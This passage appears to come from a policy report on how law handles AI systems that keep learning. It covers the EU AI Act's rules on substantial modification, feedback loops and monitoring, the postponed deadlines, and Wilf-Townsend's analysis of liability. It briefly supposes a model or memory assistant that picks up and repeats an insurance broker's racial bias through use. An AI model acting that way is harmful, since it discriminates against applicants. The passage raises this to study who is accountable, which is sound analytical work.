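The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

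Under this definition, a system needs a new assessment if learning changes it in an unplanned way that affects compliance. Providers may not know whether a change affects compliance without testing, so they need regular regression tests to find out whether the legal duty applies.

Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. A hiring system that learns from the careers of people it recommended carries this risk, because it has no data on how the people it rejected would have performed. Article 72 also requires providers to keep monitoring their systems after sale.

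None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight categories of use listed in Annex III, which include employment and education. Other high-risk duties start in August 2028, including the rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The EU Council gave the changes final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system wasn't postponed and took effect in August 2026.

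Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly just delayed its requirements. For systems that learn, the definition of high-risk may leave a more serious gap. It usually excludes ordinary chatbots and coding assistants, so Articles 15 and 43 wouldn't have covered the GPT-4o update or Cursor's training of Composer.

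### Who is responsible when users change a system

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that continual learning would undermine rules that treat a model as a finished product. The EU AI Act and SB 53 identify the models that need the most scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them. That measure becomes less reliable if a model can gain abilities in use. If each user's copy learns separately, there may be at least as many models as users.

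Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent's use of the model then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but has little ability to detect it. The developer has the expertise but didn't make the change, and the software company knew the industry's risks. Regulating companies' internal practices instead of their models wouldn't fully solve this, because important changes could happen after the developer finished its work.

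Wilf-Townsend describes his predictions as speculative because no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that keeps learning as a human brain does. But the insurance example doesn't require the model's weights to change, since an assistant with a memory could save a broker's past decisions as preferences and repeat the bias in them.

Wilf-Townsend is concerned that control would pass from developers to users. Whether it does depends partly on where the learning happens. If an AI company hosts the system and each user's memory, it can still run probes on snapshots, limit what the system saves and withdraw a bad update. If the system learns on the user's own computer, the company may never see the changed version. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies continuously, which could threaten users' privacy, or to limit how developers let their models change. Limits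 on developers would at least put the duty on the party that can test for regressions.
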